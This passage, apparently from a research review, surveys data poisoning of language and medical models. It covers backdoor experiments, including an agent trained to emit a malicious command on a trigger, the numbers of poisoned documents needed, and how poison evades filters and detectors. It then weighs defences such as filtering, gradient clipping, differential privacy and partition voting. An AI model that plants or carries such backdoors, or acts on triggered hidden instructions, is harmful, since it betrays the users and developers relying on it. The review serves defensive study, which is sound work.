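A poison rate of 0.1% is a lot, about 100 million tokens in this case. Hu and colleagues also tried lower rates with the rare string, using the largest model and a single seed. After all the later training, the success rate was 20.0% at a poison rate of 0.1%, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The last two figures differ by only about six of the roughly 1,000 test prompts, a difference Hu and colleagues attribute to chance.

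The lowest rate corresponded to 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens. At that rate, the agent produced the malicious command on only one prompt in 70, even with 32 tries at each. Souly and colleagues reliably made their models produce gibberish with a tenth as many documents and slightly less text. The experiments differ in too many ways to explain the gap. The malicious command may be harder to learn than gibberish, or the later training may have hidden much of the behaviour, although at a poisoning rate of 0.1% the success rate hardly changed between the stages of that training.

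So the number 250 should not be applied to agents. We don't yet know whether agents need a larger but still near-constant number, because Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training text throughout. To find out, researchers would need to fix the number of poisoned documents and increase the clean data, as Souly and colleagues did. Even this malicious command was a fixed piece of text, and neither team tested a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings, such as one that writes a different security flaw into each program it edits.

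The studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues' success rate with the naturally occurring trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for beliefs after further training. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept 7.4 of its 18.6 percentage points, while the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The results may differ because the later training contained many examples of balanced answers but none of the trigger. If so, the later training would defend better against propaganda than against backdoors.

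### Experiments and scenarios in medicine

The best-known medical experiment tested whether poisoned data could instill a false belief, rather than a backdoor. Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with medical misinformation. In their vaccine test, that was one million of 100 billion tokens, in about 2,000 articles. Harmful answers increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*.

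The effect was modest, but NYU Langone, the medical centre where the researchers work, reports that common benchmarks failed to pick out the poisoned models. Reading the training data would not have been practical either, because expert screening of such large datasets is prohibitively expensive, according to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) tested a later stage of training by fine-tuning existing models on poisoned medical examples. The models learned to give harmful advice, but their scores on standard medical benchmarks barely changed. Fine-tuning is closer to what a hospital would do with its own records, because it would probably start from an existing model.

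*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what poisoning could do in hospitals. The researchers reviewed 41 security studies and used them to construct eight hypothetical attacks, but did not run an experiment. From the studies, they concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a medical system, with success rates typically 60% or more.

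Those counts come mostly from outside medicine. The evidence on image models comes largely from tests on everyday photographs, with some on medical images. The summary row labelled clinical documentation and diagnosis rests on standard language datasets. The counts are a reasonable warning, but a hospital can't use them to estimate how many altered X-rays would mislead its own model.

In one scenario, an employee inserts 250 to 300 altered images into a million-image dataset so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. Doctors might mistake the errors for existing inequalities in care. Abtahi and colleagues give this scenario medium confidence because it rests on studies in related fields. They give low confidence to an unprecedented scenario in which 200 to 500 people pose as patients and describe scripted symptoms.

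### Does scarcity make an attack easier?

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a backdoor seems to depend little on the size of the dataset. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, a dataset of 1,000 examples needed almost as many as one of 100,000. A random check is more likely to include poisoned records when the dataset is small, because they make up more of it. If 250 of 10,000 records are false, a random check of 200 will include five of them on average. If the same 250 were in a dataset of a million, the check would most likely include none. Checking helps only if the person doing it can recognise a false record.

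Repetition could remove part of that advantage. A developer with little data trains for several epochs, so the model sees every poisoned record several times. Abtahi and colleagues calculate that 250 poisoned samples would give 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five epochs. If each repeat taught the model as much as a new example, an attacker would need proportionally fewer records. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for only one epoch, so their results do not show whether repeats are that effective.

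Scarce data helps an attacker who wants to shift a belief or an estimated risk. The 1,000 false outcomes halved the implant's recorded failure rate in one hospital but barely changed it in the larger network. Models of rare diseases are especially vulnerable because their training data may include only a few dozen true records to offset the false ones.

Pooling records with other hospitals would ease the shortage of data and reduce the effect of false outcomes, but it does little against a backdoor and adds more people who could insert one. In an example from Abtahi and colleagues, 50 institutions contribute 20,000 records each, and 250 poisoned records from one of them make up 0.025% of the total. If privacy rules stop the partners from inspecting one another's records, they may be unable to find the source.

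### Detection delay

Abtahi and colleagues estimate that hospitals would typically take 6 to 12 months to discover poisoning. Their estimates range from 3–6 months for a system that schedules operations to 3–5 years for one that allocates donated organs. They think poisoning might never be discovered in some scenarios. These figures are expert judgments about hypothetical attacks, and no hospital has measured such a delay.

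Slow data is one reason to expect long delays. If the invented hospital's model wrongly predicts that patients will do well in the year after an operation, doctors may not see the error until that year is over. Detecting a pattern takes longer, because the hospital needs enough bad outcomes to rule out chance. The organ allocation estimate is long for the same reasons. Surgeons in the United States perform only about 40,000 transplants a year, and the effect of a poor match may take years to appear.

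A long delay also makes recovery harder, because the hospital has to discard more suspect records. The figures in the table are for a hospital that holds 100,000 records when it discovers the tampering.

| Time until discovery | Records discarded | Rise in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10,000 | 3% |
| 1 year | 20,000 | 7% |
| 3 years | 60,000 | 32% |

If records are collected at a constant rate, replacing those gathered during an attack takes as long as the attack stayed hidden. A similar number of poisoned examples might be enough to put a backdoor in a hospital's model or a web developer's, but the hospital would take far longer to recover.

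### Attacks outside the laboratory

All the experiments above used poison that researchers had made. Real attempts are easiest to document in systems that learn continually from their users. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, reported at least four large-scale attempts over a few months to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Spammers had poisoned the labels by marking huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate, hoping the filter would learn to let similar messages through.

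Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage companies from training on them without permission. Researchers at the University of Chicago released a free tool for this, Nightshade, in January 2024, and people downloaded it about 250,000 times in five days. The download count doesn't show whether any company trained on enough poisoned pictures to damage a model.

It is harder to say whether propaganda has poisoned language models. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network called Pravda in about a third of its tests. The network publishes millions of articles and seems to have few human readers, so it may be aimed at AI systems. But some of the chatbots cited its articles directly, which suggests that they found them through live web search, and the test could not show how much, if anything,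 came from training data.

Attackers may also find it easier to target a deployed model. Anyone who can put text in front of the model can try to mislead it immediately, without waiting months for a developer to train a new one. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, hidden instructions in web pages or clinical notes are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data for systems that retrieve documents or act as agents.

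Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, looked for evidence of a much larger attack, in which a trigger would activate hidden instructions in many agents and cause widespread destruction. Experiments have demonstrated the parts of this attack separately, and some parts have occurred in real incidents, but Matsuoka found no public record of the whole sequence up to 5 August 2026. The lack of a record is weak evidence about whether ordinary poisoning has happened, since that could be much smaller. An untriggered backdoor leaves no incident to report, and a company that finds one has little reason to publicise it.

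## How much does corrupted data lower a model's overall quality?

An attacker can plant a backdoor with so little poisoned data that the model's average loss hardly changes, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 documents. Larger amounts of bad data, whether planted or accidental, can make a model worse at everything. Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1960s.

### The contamination floor

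The simpler problem is to estimate an average when some of the measurements are false. In a model Peter Huber proposed in 1964, each measurement comes from the right distribution with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution with probability ε. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) uses a version in which the other distribution can be anything and is unknown to the statistician.

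Suppose the invented hospital wants to know its patients' average blood pressure. The true readings follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 units, and 1% of the records are false. If each false record has an extra zero, so that 120 becomes 1,200, the ordinary average rises by about 11 units. The median, or middle value, barely moves, because it doesn't depend on how far out a false reading lies. An attacker can shift the median most by putting all the false readings on one side, which moves it by 0.0127 standard deviations, or about 0.25 units.

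No other method can guarantee a smaller error. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) explains that when two distributions are close enough, an attacker can add false data that makes them impossible to tell apart. At ε = 1%, an attacker can do this to two normal distributions whose averages differ by up to about 0.025 standard deviations. Any method gives the same answer for both, so for at least one of them it must be wrong by at least half that distance, which is again 0.0127.

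Collecting more records reduces sampling error, the part of the error due to chance, but does not reduce the error caused by false records if 1% of the new records are also false.

| Records | Sampling error of the median | Contamination floor | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

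Beyond roughly 10,000 records, the sampling error is below the floor and collecting more data helps little. The crossing point is about 1/ε² records, where ε is the poison rate, so it would be a million at a rate of 0.1%. The 2015 paper finds the same pattern in most of the problems it covers, where the best achievable squared error is roughly ε² or the error with clean data, whichever is larger.

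The floor depends on the false data pulling in one direction. *Robust Covariance Estimation for Approximate Factor Models* (2016) notes that Huber's own analysis assumed symmetrical contamination. False readings above and below the average then cancel out. Accidental errors may be nearly symmetrical, but an attacker has no reason to balance the false data.

### Measuring the damage in language models

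Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage to language models grows with the poison rate. They trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, on web text with different shares of poison. The poisoned examples contained a trigger followed by random characters or, in a second set of runs, by French text. Each poisoned model had a clean counterpart with the same design, number of training tokens and training schedule. The team then compared the two models' perplexity on clean text, using

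Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

A Δ of 0.05 means that poisoning raised perplexity by 5%. The results roughly followed a power law,

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where the exponent a sets how quickly the damage shrinks as the poison rate falls. With a = 1, a tenth of the poison does a tenth of the damage. With a = 1.5 it does about a thirtieth, and with a = 2 a hundredth.

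The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and both a and C changed. By the end of their planned training, larger models had higher values of both. a started near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. The amount of training data partly confounds the trend with size, because the largest model trained on 39.9 billion tokens, about twice as many as the rule used for the other sizes would have given it.

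This drift makes it harder to predict the damage to a large model from small runs. The constants in the next table are invented, but they change in the direction that Halder and colleagues report.

| Poison rate | Small model (C = 1, a = 1) | Large model (C = 3, a = 1.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 15% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.04% |

A developer who assumed that the large model would behave like the small one would underestimate the damage at a poison rate of 10% and overestimate it at 0.1%. So higher values of C and a together make larger models more fragile only above some poison rate, here about 2.6%.

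Extrapolating to lower poison rates is risky even for a single model. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than most backdoor studies because they wanted to see a change in overall quality. If a developer extends the curve to a rate 1,000 times lower, an error of 0.2 in the exponent changes the predicted damage by a factor of four.

At low rates, the damage may also be too small to detect. At a loss of about 2, repeated trillion-token runs differ in perplexity by roughly 0.1% through chance alone. With the small model's constants, any poison rate below 0.1% would do less damage than that.

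### Why a fractional exponent is surprising

Standard theory predicts an exponent of 2. Suppose that a model has a single parameter θ. Its loss on clean data is ½θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and its loss on poison is ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × ½θ² + ε × ½(θ − 1)²

The minimum is at θ = ε, so the parameter θ shifts in proportion to the poison rate ε. The loss on clean data is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift raises it by only ½ε². Doubling the poison rate therefore doubles the shift and quadruples the increase in clean-data loss.

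Halder and colleagues prove that the same holds for models with any number of parameters, as long as the loss depends smoothly on the parameters and clean training ends at a well-defined minimum. Under these conditions, a more complicated loss function adds terms in ε³, ε⁴ and so on, but all the powers are whole numbers.

If training stops before the minimum, the loss on clean data still has a nonzero slope, and the damage includes a term proportional to ε. The experiment's design would also produce such a term, because both models in each pair trained on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned one trained on slightly fewer clean tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, losing 1% of the clean text would raise the perplexity of the 774-million-parameter model by about 0.14%. These effects can explain an exponent of 1, but not a fractional exponent.

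To get one, Halder and colleagues combine heavy-tailed data with clipping. In heavy-tailed data, extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. In their model, the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q), so a smaller q means more extremes. With q = 3, one value in 1,000 is above 10. Clipping replaces every value above a limit τ with τ.

Clipping at a limit τ caps how far a poisoned example can pull the model, but it also discards real information in extreme clean examples. With plenty of data, the error from clipping clean examples is proportional to τ^(−(q−1)), which shrinks as τ rises, while the error from poison is proportional to ε × τ, which grows. The total error is lowest when the two are about equal, at τ of roughly ε^(−1/q). Each error is then about ε^(1−1/q), so the damage, which is the square of the total error, is proportional to ε^(2−2/q).

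At q = 3 and ε = 1%, the best limit is about 4.6. Both errors are then about 0.046, which squares to about 0.002. The exponent is a fraction because the best limit changes with the poison rate. If the limit were fixed, the damage from poison would again follow a whole-number power of the poison rate.

### When data is scarce

The result changes when there is little data relative to the number of parameters the model has to learn. Halder and colleagues use a form of linear regression in which each example carries information about only one parameter. If there are 1,000 examples per parameter and 1% are poisoned, each parameter gets about ten poisoned examples and 990 clean ones to outweigh them. If there are only two examples per parameter, most parameters get no poisoned examples, but those that do have almost no clean data to offset them.

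A poisoned parameter is then wrong by an amount proportional to the clipping limit τ, which adds an amount proportional to τ² to the squared error. The share of parameters affected is proportional to ε, so the average damage from poison is proportional to ε × τ² rather than (ε × τ)². Clipping clean examples adds an error of about τ^(−q). The total damage is therefore smallest when τ is about ε^(−1/(q+2)), where it is proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

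For q = 3 and ε = 1%, the best limit is now about 2.5, and the damage is about 0.01^0.6, or 0.06. That is nearly 30 times the damage with plentiful data, which is 0.002. The next table gives the exponents for other tails, with the values at a poison rate of 1% in brackets.

| Tail, q | Scarce data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.35 (0.19) | 0.18 (0.43) |
| 2 | 0.50 (0.10) | 1.00 (0.01) |
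| 3 | 0.60 (0.06) | 1.33 (0.002) |
| 4 | 0.67 (0.05) | 1.50 (0.001) |

All these values leave out constant factors, so the gap between the columns could be larger or smaller. Those constants do not change the effect of reducing the poison. At q = 3, removing nine-tenths of the poison cuts the damage by a factor of about 22 when data is plentiful but only 4 when it is scarce. If the same held for real models, a developer with little data would have to find nearly all the poison to get much benefit.

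The first row is an exception. When q is below about 1.24, extreme values are so common that plentiful data has the smaller exponent. Halder and colleagues' simulations agreed with the predicted exponents for q between 1.5 and 4. The simulations used the same regression model, so they confirm the mathematics but provide little evidence about language models.

This result differs from the blood-pressure example, in which contamination mattered least in the smallest samples, because the model has many more things to learn from its data. All the blood-pressure readings contribute to a single average, so the true readings always outnumber the false ones by 99 to 1. A model that has to learn thousands of things from a few examples each can be right about most of them and badly wrong about the few whose examples were poisoned.

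### From the regression model to language models

Language models aren't trained by clipping extreme examples in this way, but Halder and colleagues argue that stopping training has a similar effect. Training corrects the parameters first along directions in which the loss changes steeply. Directions in which the loss is almost flat take much longer, so a finite run leaves them partly unlearned, just as clipping leaves out the extremes. The argument holds only if very flat directions are common enough to form a heavy tail, and the team found signs of such a tail in a model with 168 million parameters trained on 3 billion tokens. They say several other steps in the argument are assumptions that still need testing.

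The larger models' exponents may also have a simpler explanation. At any given training time, Halder and colleagues' formula for language models contains only terms proportional to ε and ε². The fractional power emerges when training time increases as the poison rate falls, but their experiments compared all the poison rates at the same training time. A sum of the two terms can look like a fractional power over a limited range. For example, ε + 50ε² rises from 0.015 at a poison rate of 1% to 0.6 at 10%, a 40-fold increase that would correspond to an exponent of 1.6. The team considers a linear term insufficient to explain the larger models' exponents. Runs over a wider range of poison rates would help to settle this, because a sum of two powers would curve on a logarithmic chart instead of following the straight line of a true power law. But a sum of positive terms could not produce an exponent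 below 1, so the smaller models would need another explanation.

The theory suggests that scarce data makes a model more sensitive to poison, but the evidence comes from a simplified regression model. Halder and colleagues set the number of training tokens according to model size, so their language-model runs don't isolate the effect of data scarcity. A direct test would keep the model and the poison rate fixed and change only the amount of unique data.

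### Scaling laws that include data quality

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, come closer to that test, though with random noise instead of deliberate poison. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens of web text. In up to half of the text samples, they replaced half the tokens with random ones. They then fitted

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E

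where Q is the share of samples left intact. This is the Chinchilla law with a data term that grows as quality falls. The fit gave β = 0.40 and γ = 0.40.

With these constants, corrupting 10% of the samples raises the loss by about 0.042 at 100 million tokens and 0.007 at 10 billion. The same rate of corruption was therefore about six times as harmful with the smaller dataset, this time in a real language model. But the comparison covers only one model size and one pass over the data, and the increase has a simpler cause than in Halder and colleagues' theory.

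Since β and γ are nearly equal, the data term is close to B/(D × Q)^β. Under this law, corrupting 10% of a dataset's samples does about as much harm as removing them. The ratio γ/β determines how fast the effective amount of data falls as quality drops. Subramanyam and colleagues instead interpret a γ below 1 as a sign that it falls more slowly than quality, which doesn't follow from their formula because β also affects the conversion from loss to data. The ratio is about 1.0 here and 0.86 when they tested the same models on other text. In a separate experiment on translating English into German, it was about 0.7, so the corrupted sentence pairs seem to have kept some of their value.

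This law also has no contamination floor, since the extra loss from noise shrinks toward zero as D grows with Q fixed. That doesn't contradict the earlier floor, which describes the worst contamination an attacker could choose, because random tokens don't push the model toward any particular wrong answer. At low corruption rates, the law makes the extra loss proportional to ε (a = 1) at every model size and stage of training. Halder and colleagues' drifting exponents suggest that this is too simple, at least for their kinds of poison.

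Wrong labels can be worse than missing ones. Subramanyam and colleagues cite a classical result that when yes-or-no labels flip at random with probability η, D noisy examples are worth about D × (1 − 2η)² clean ones. If 1% of the hospital's 100,000 outcomes were wrong at random, the records would be worth about 96,000 correct ones, and the data term would rise by about 1.2%, compared with 7% if the hospital discarded a year of records. So if the errors are random, and the hospital can estimate their rate and correct for it, it does better to keep the records. The calculation doesn't cover the 1,000 false implant outcomes, because they all err in the same direction and concern the same device.

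Other laws define quality differently. According to Subramanyam and colleagues, Chang and colleagues (2024) measure how repetitive a text is, based on how far it can be compressed, and how much of it is synthetic. Chen and colleagues (2025) measure how closely examples cluster together, and Goyal and colleagues (2024) measure how data loses value as it is repeated. None of these measures would distinguish a true sentence from a false one of similar style.

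### When junk is harmless or useful

Most low-quality web text is uninformative rather than false. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes it as templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments of advertising, from which a model learns little about language in general. Developers usually filter out such text, but this discards a lot of data. One widely used set of filters keeps only about 2% of the tokens in Common Crawl.

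Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether filtering helps when compute is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version for many epochs. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the full sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, the full sample eventually gave a lower loss than any of the filtered versions.

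They also deliberately added junk to the training data. Strings of random letters hurt small models, but the harm shrank as the models grew. Web pages with their words in random order helped large models. Such pages still show which words tend to occur together. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with these pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the normal text eight to one.

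Developers still have reason to filter their data. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on a version cleaned with a standard filter only at about 10^30 operations, around 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. Unfiltered text overtakes filtered text much earlier when the dataset is small. With a billion-parameter model, this happened after about one epoch for the 670-million-token sample and about ten epochs for a sample of 10 billion tokens. Strict filtering could therefore hurt developers with little data and plenty of compute the most.

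*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) seems to disagree, reporting that several epochs on a small, high-quality set of German text consistently beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one. But Mohri and colleagues' unfiltered text usually won only after repeated passes, so the German experiments may have stopped too early to show the same effect. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text on a large scale and that tiny sets of excellent text lack diversity. The right amount of filtering probably depends on compute, as Goyal and colleagues argued for models that combine images and text.

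Other experiments with random noise had similar results. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) trained versions of GPT-2 on text with 5% random noise, and Mohri and colleagues describe the resulting drop in performance as small. Noise may also make training unstable, making the loss rise sharply instead of falling. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) tested this with random tokens and found that it made little difference which tokens the noise contained.

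A short calculation shows why recognisable junk can do so little harm. Suppose a share ε of the training documents is junk and a perfect learner learns the mixture exactly. It gives every clean document at least 1 − ε times the probability it would have given after training on clean text alone. Its total loss on the document therefore rises by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is about 0.01 at ε = 1%, or 0.00001 per token for a 1,000-token document.

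Corrupted data should mostly harm predictions of the first few tokens, before the text reveals whether it is junk. Mohri and colleagues found this pattern in a model trained on two shuffled pages for every normal one. Its average loss was lower than that of the model trained without the shuffled pages, but its loss on the first token of a document was not. Real models are not perfect learners, and small ones may lack the capacity to keep the two kinds of text apart. That may be why Halder and colleagues measured damage even though a trigger marked all their poisoned data.

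The calculation limits only the average loss, and a model with a low average loss can still make errors about rare subjects. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be the main exception to their findings, since a model trained repeatedly on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. They used another language model to check web pages related to exam questions in four subjects. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by at least 12 to 1.

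## Can training be made to withstand poisoned data?

A developer who suspects poisoning rarely knows which examples are false. They can try to filter out the false examples before training, limit how far any one example can move the model, or train several models on separate parts of the data and combine their predictions by vote. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) lists these three approaches and states that they either fail against new kinds of attack or work only in particular training settings. The approaches also use up very different amounts of data.

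### Filtering out suspicious examples

The simplest filters look for outliers, such as a blood pressure of 1,200 or a passage that is very hard for a language model to predict. They depend on poison looking unusual. Gibberish does, but a fluent false claim or an altered outcome in a patient's record may not. In one test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a filter for hard-to-predict text caught only 2.8% of the poison at a threshold that flagged 5% of the clean examples. Flagging 5% of all examples at random would have caught more.

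Representation methods instead use the long list of numbers that a model computes as it processes each example. Examples that teach the same backdoor may have similar lists even when they look ordinary to a reader. One such method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which these lists vary most and removes the examples whose lists lie furthest along it.

This works only if the poison accounts for enough of the variation. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 along some direction, and a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned and lies d standard deviations away. The poison then adds about ε × d² to the variance, which matches the clean variation when d = 1/√ε. At a poison rate of 1%, the poisoned examples have to lie about 10 standard deviations away. For 250 documents among 100 million, they would have to lie more than 600 away. Searching one category of data at a time helps,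 but the signal from a fixed number of poisoned documents still weakens as the dataset grows, and the number needed for a backdoor stayed nearly constant in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

Influence methods start from a suspicious prediction and work backwards. They estimate how the loss on that prediction would change if the developer removed a training example z and retrained:

change in loss on x ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

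Here n is the number of training examples. ∇L(x) and ∇L(z) are gradients, lists of numbers that show how each example's loss changes as each parameter changes. H describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained model's parameters. If doctors noticed that the invented hospital's model was too optimistic about an implant, the formula could rank the training records by how much they contributed to the error. However, the formula is only an approximation for large neural networks, and it needs a known bad prediction to start from, which the developer won't have if nobody has triggered the backdoor.

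Draganov, Dur and colleagues reported in *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026) that one kind of poison survived all 11 data-level defences they tested.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 100 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 248 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 400 would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged documents at a minute each would take one person almost a working year.

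A web developer can discard the documents that a detector flags. This removes 0.1% of the data, which raises the data term by about 0.03%. If the detector catches 99% of 250 poisoned documents, two or three remain, and Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed even with 100. But 99% is a generous assumption. A detector that caught only 2.8% of the poison would leave 243 documents, and an attacker who knew about the better detector could plant 25,000 documents to get 250 past it.

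Suppose the hospital trains a model on 4,000 patients who had the same operation, ten of whom had a rare complication. The same detector would wrongly flag about four records. If the detector is an outlier filter, all four could come from the group of ten, because patients with rare complications have unusual records. If the model had to learn about that group separately, losing four of the ten records would raise the group's data term by 17%.

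The hospital would also struggle to set such a strict threshold, because measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% takes thousands of records known to be clean. At a 5% rate, the filter would flag about 200 clean records, possibly including all ten complications.

The small number of records makes checking practical. At 15 minutes each, staff could compare 200 records with the original charts in 50 hours and keep the sound ones. This would catch an outcome changed in the training database, but not one that an insider had also changed in the chart.

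### Limiting each example's effect

Unlike filtering, gradient clipping doesn't require the developer to identify the poisoned examples, because it applies the same limit to every example. At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient for each example in a batch and shortens any gradient longer than a limit C. In a batch of 1,000 examples, each example can then contribute at most C/1,000 to the average gradient.

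Clipping works best against poisoned examples that produce large gradients. A backdoor may not need large gradients, because clean data rarely produces gradients that oppose it. Clipping also discards real information, as in Halder and colleagues' regression model. Here the information is about rare cases, which tend to have large gradients because the model predicts them badly.

To turn the limit into a guarantee, developers add random noise to the clipped gradients. The usual method, DP-SGD, comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for hiding whether any particular example was in a dataset. The standard requires that, for any two datasets that differ in one example and any possible result of training,

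P(result with the example) ≤ e^λ × P(result without it) + δ

and that the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. A smaller λ gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (Researchers usually write ε for λ, but ε already stands for the poison rate.)

A guarantee against poisoning follows, because a model that barely depends on any one example can't depend much on a few. Suppose that a developer trains many models with fresh noise, and 99% of them give the same answer to a yes-or-no question. Ignoring δ, changing R examples can raise the share giving the other answer from 1% to at most e^(Rλ) × 1%. The majority holds as long as that is below 50%, so

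R < ln(50)/λ

With λ = 0.1, the answer withstands 39 changed examples. With λ = 2, it withstands only one.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) replaces this rough rule with a tighter numerical calculation and extends it to attackers who alter both the training data and the input to the finished model. Its guarantees for DP-SGD were stronger than those of earlier work, but the tests used only MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The method requires training many models and can lower accuracy. The guarantee also weakens with each additional pass over the data, because a poisoned example can affect the model again. Developers with little data, who depend most on repeated passes, therefore get less protection.

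Google has used DP-SGD to train a whole language model with 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model meets the standard with λ = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team's aim was privacy, and it did not test poisoning. By the rule above, even a 99% majority would withstand only one poisoned sequence, but the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would fill about 410 sequences. Tighter calculations would raise the number of poisoned sequences that the majority could withstand, but not to hundreds.

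VaultGemma lost a lot of quality, performing about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, compared with 40% for Google's ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. Part of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe.

The noise also means this method needs a lot of data. DP-SGD adds a fixed amount of noise to the sum of the gradients, so a larger batch reduces its effect. VaultGemma used about 518,000 sequences at each of 100,000 steps, or roughly 53 trillion tokens including repeats. The team chose these settings with a method from *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) that relates quality to compute and privacy. The predicted loss was within 1% of the final loss.

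The hospital could not copy this because, even if it used all 100,000 records at every step, the same noise setting would leave about five times as much noise in the average gradient. It would also lose the extra privacy that comes from sampling records at random, so it would have to add still more noise. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far fewer steps and would need less noise, but it would protect only the hospital's own records, not the data used to train the original model.

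Developers can also add noise to the data instead of the gradients. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train models on random samples of the data with noise added to the examples and labels, then combine the models' predictions. The resulting guarantees can cover an attacker who changes a limited number of examples by a limited amount each. Such guarantees suit scans with slightly altered pixels better than records with false outcomes, because a small change to a record can turn a death into a recovery.

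### Voting among separately trained models

Voting gives a guarantee that is much easier to derive. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on each prediction. A fixed calculation on each example decides which part it joins, so adding a poisoned example can't move any of the others to a different part.

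Suppose there are 50 parts and the models vote 35 to 15 for one diagnosis over another. Inserting a poisoned example affects one part, and at worst switches that model's vote from the leading diagnosis to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. After nine switches the leader is still ahead, 26 to 24, and after ten the vote is tied. The prediction therefore withstands at least nine poisoned examples, or ten if the tie-breaking rule favours the leader.

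In general, if the leader has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction can't change unless the number of poisoned examples exceeds

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2, rounded down

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. The developer doesn't have to know what the poison looks like, or which parts contain it. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger works only because of poisoned training data.

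Altering an existing record counts as two changes, since it removes the true version and inserts a false one that may join a different part. Nine changes would then allow for only four altered records. The hospital could avoid this by using a patient number that the attacker can't change to assign each record to a part, so that a false outcome affects only one part.

The guarantee is only that the prediction won't change. The prediction may still be wrong, and dividing the data makes errors more likely. With 50 parts, each model learns from 2% of the data, which multiplies its data term by 50^0.3, or about 3.2. Voting recovers some of the lost accuracy, as Levine and Feizi's results show. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which the vote was both correct and guaranteed on at least half the test images.

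| Training data | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST, 60,000 digits | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 photographs | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are so easy to learn that models trained on just 50 examples each can vote well. For photographs, splitting the training data into 250 parts instead of 50 reduced the protection, because the models became less accurate and their votes more divided.

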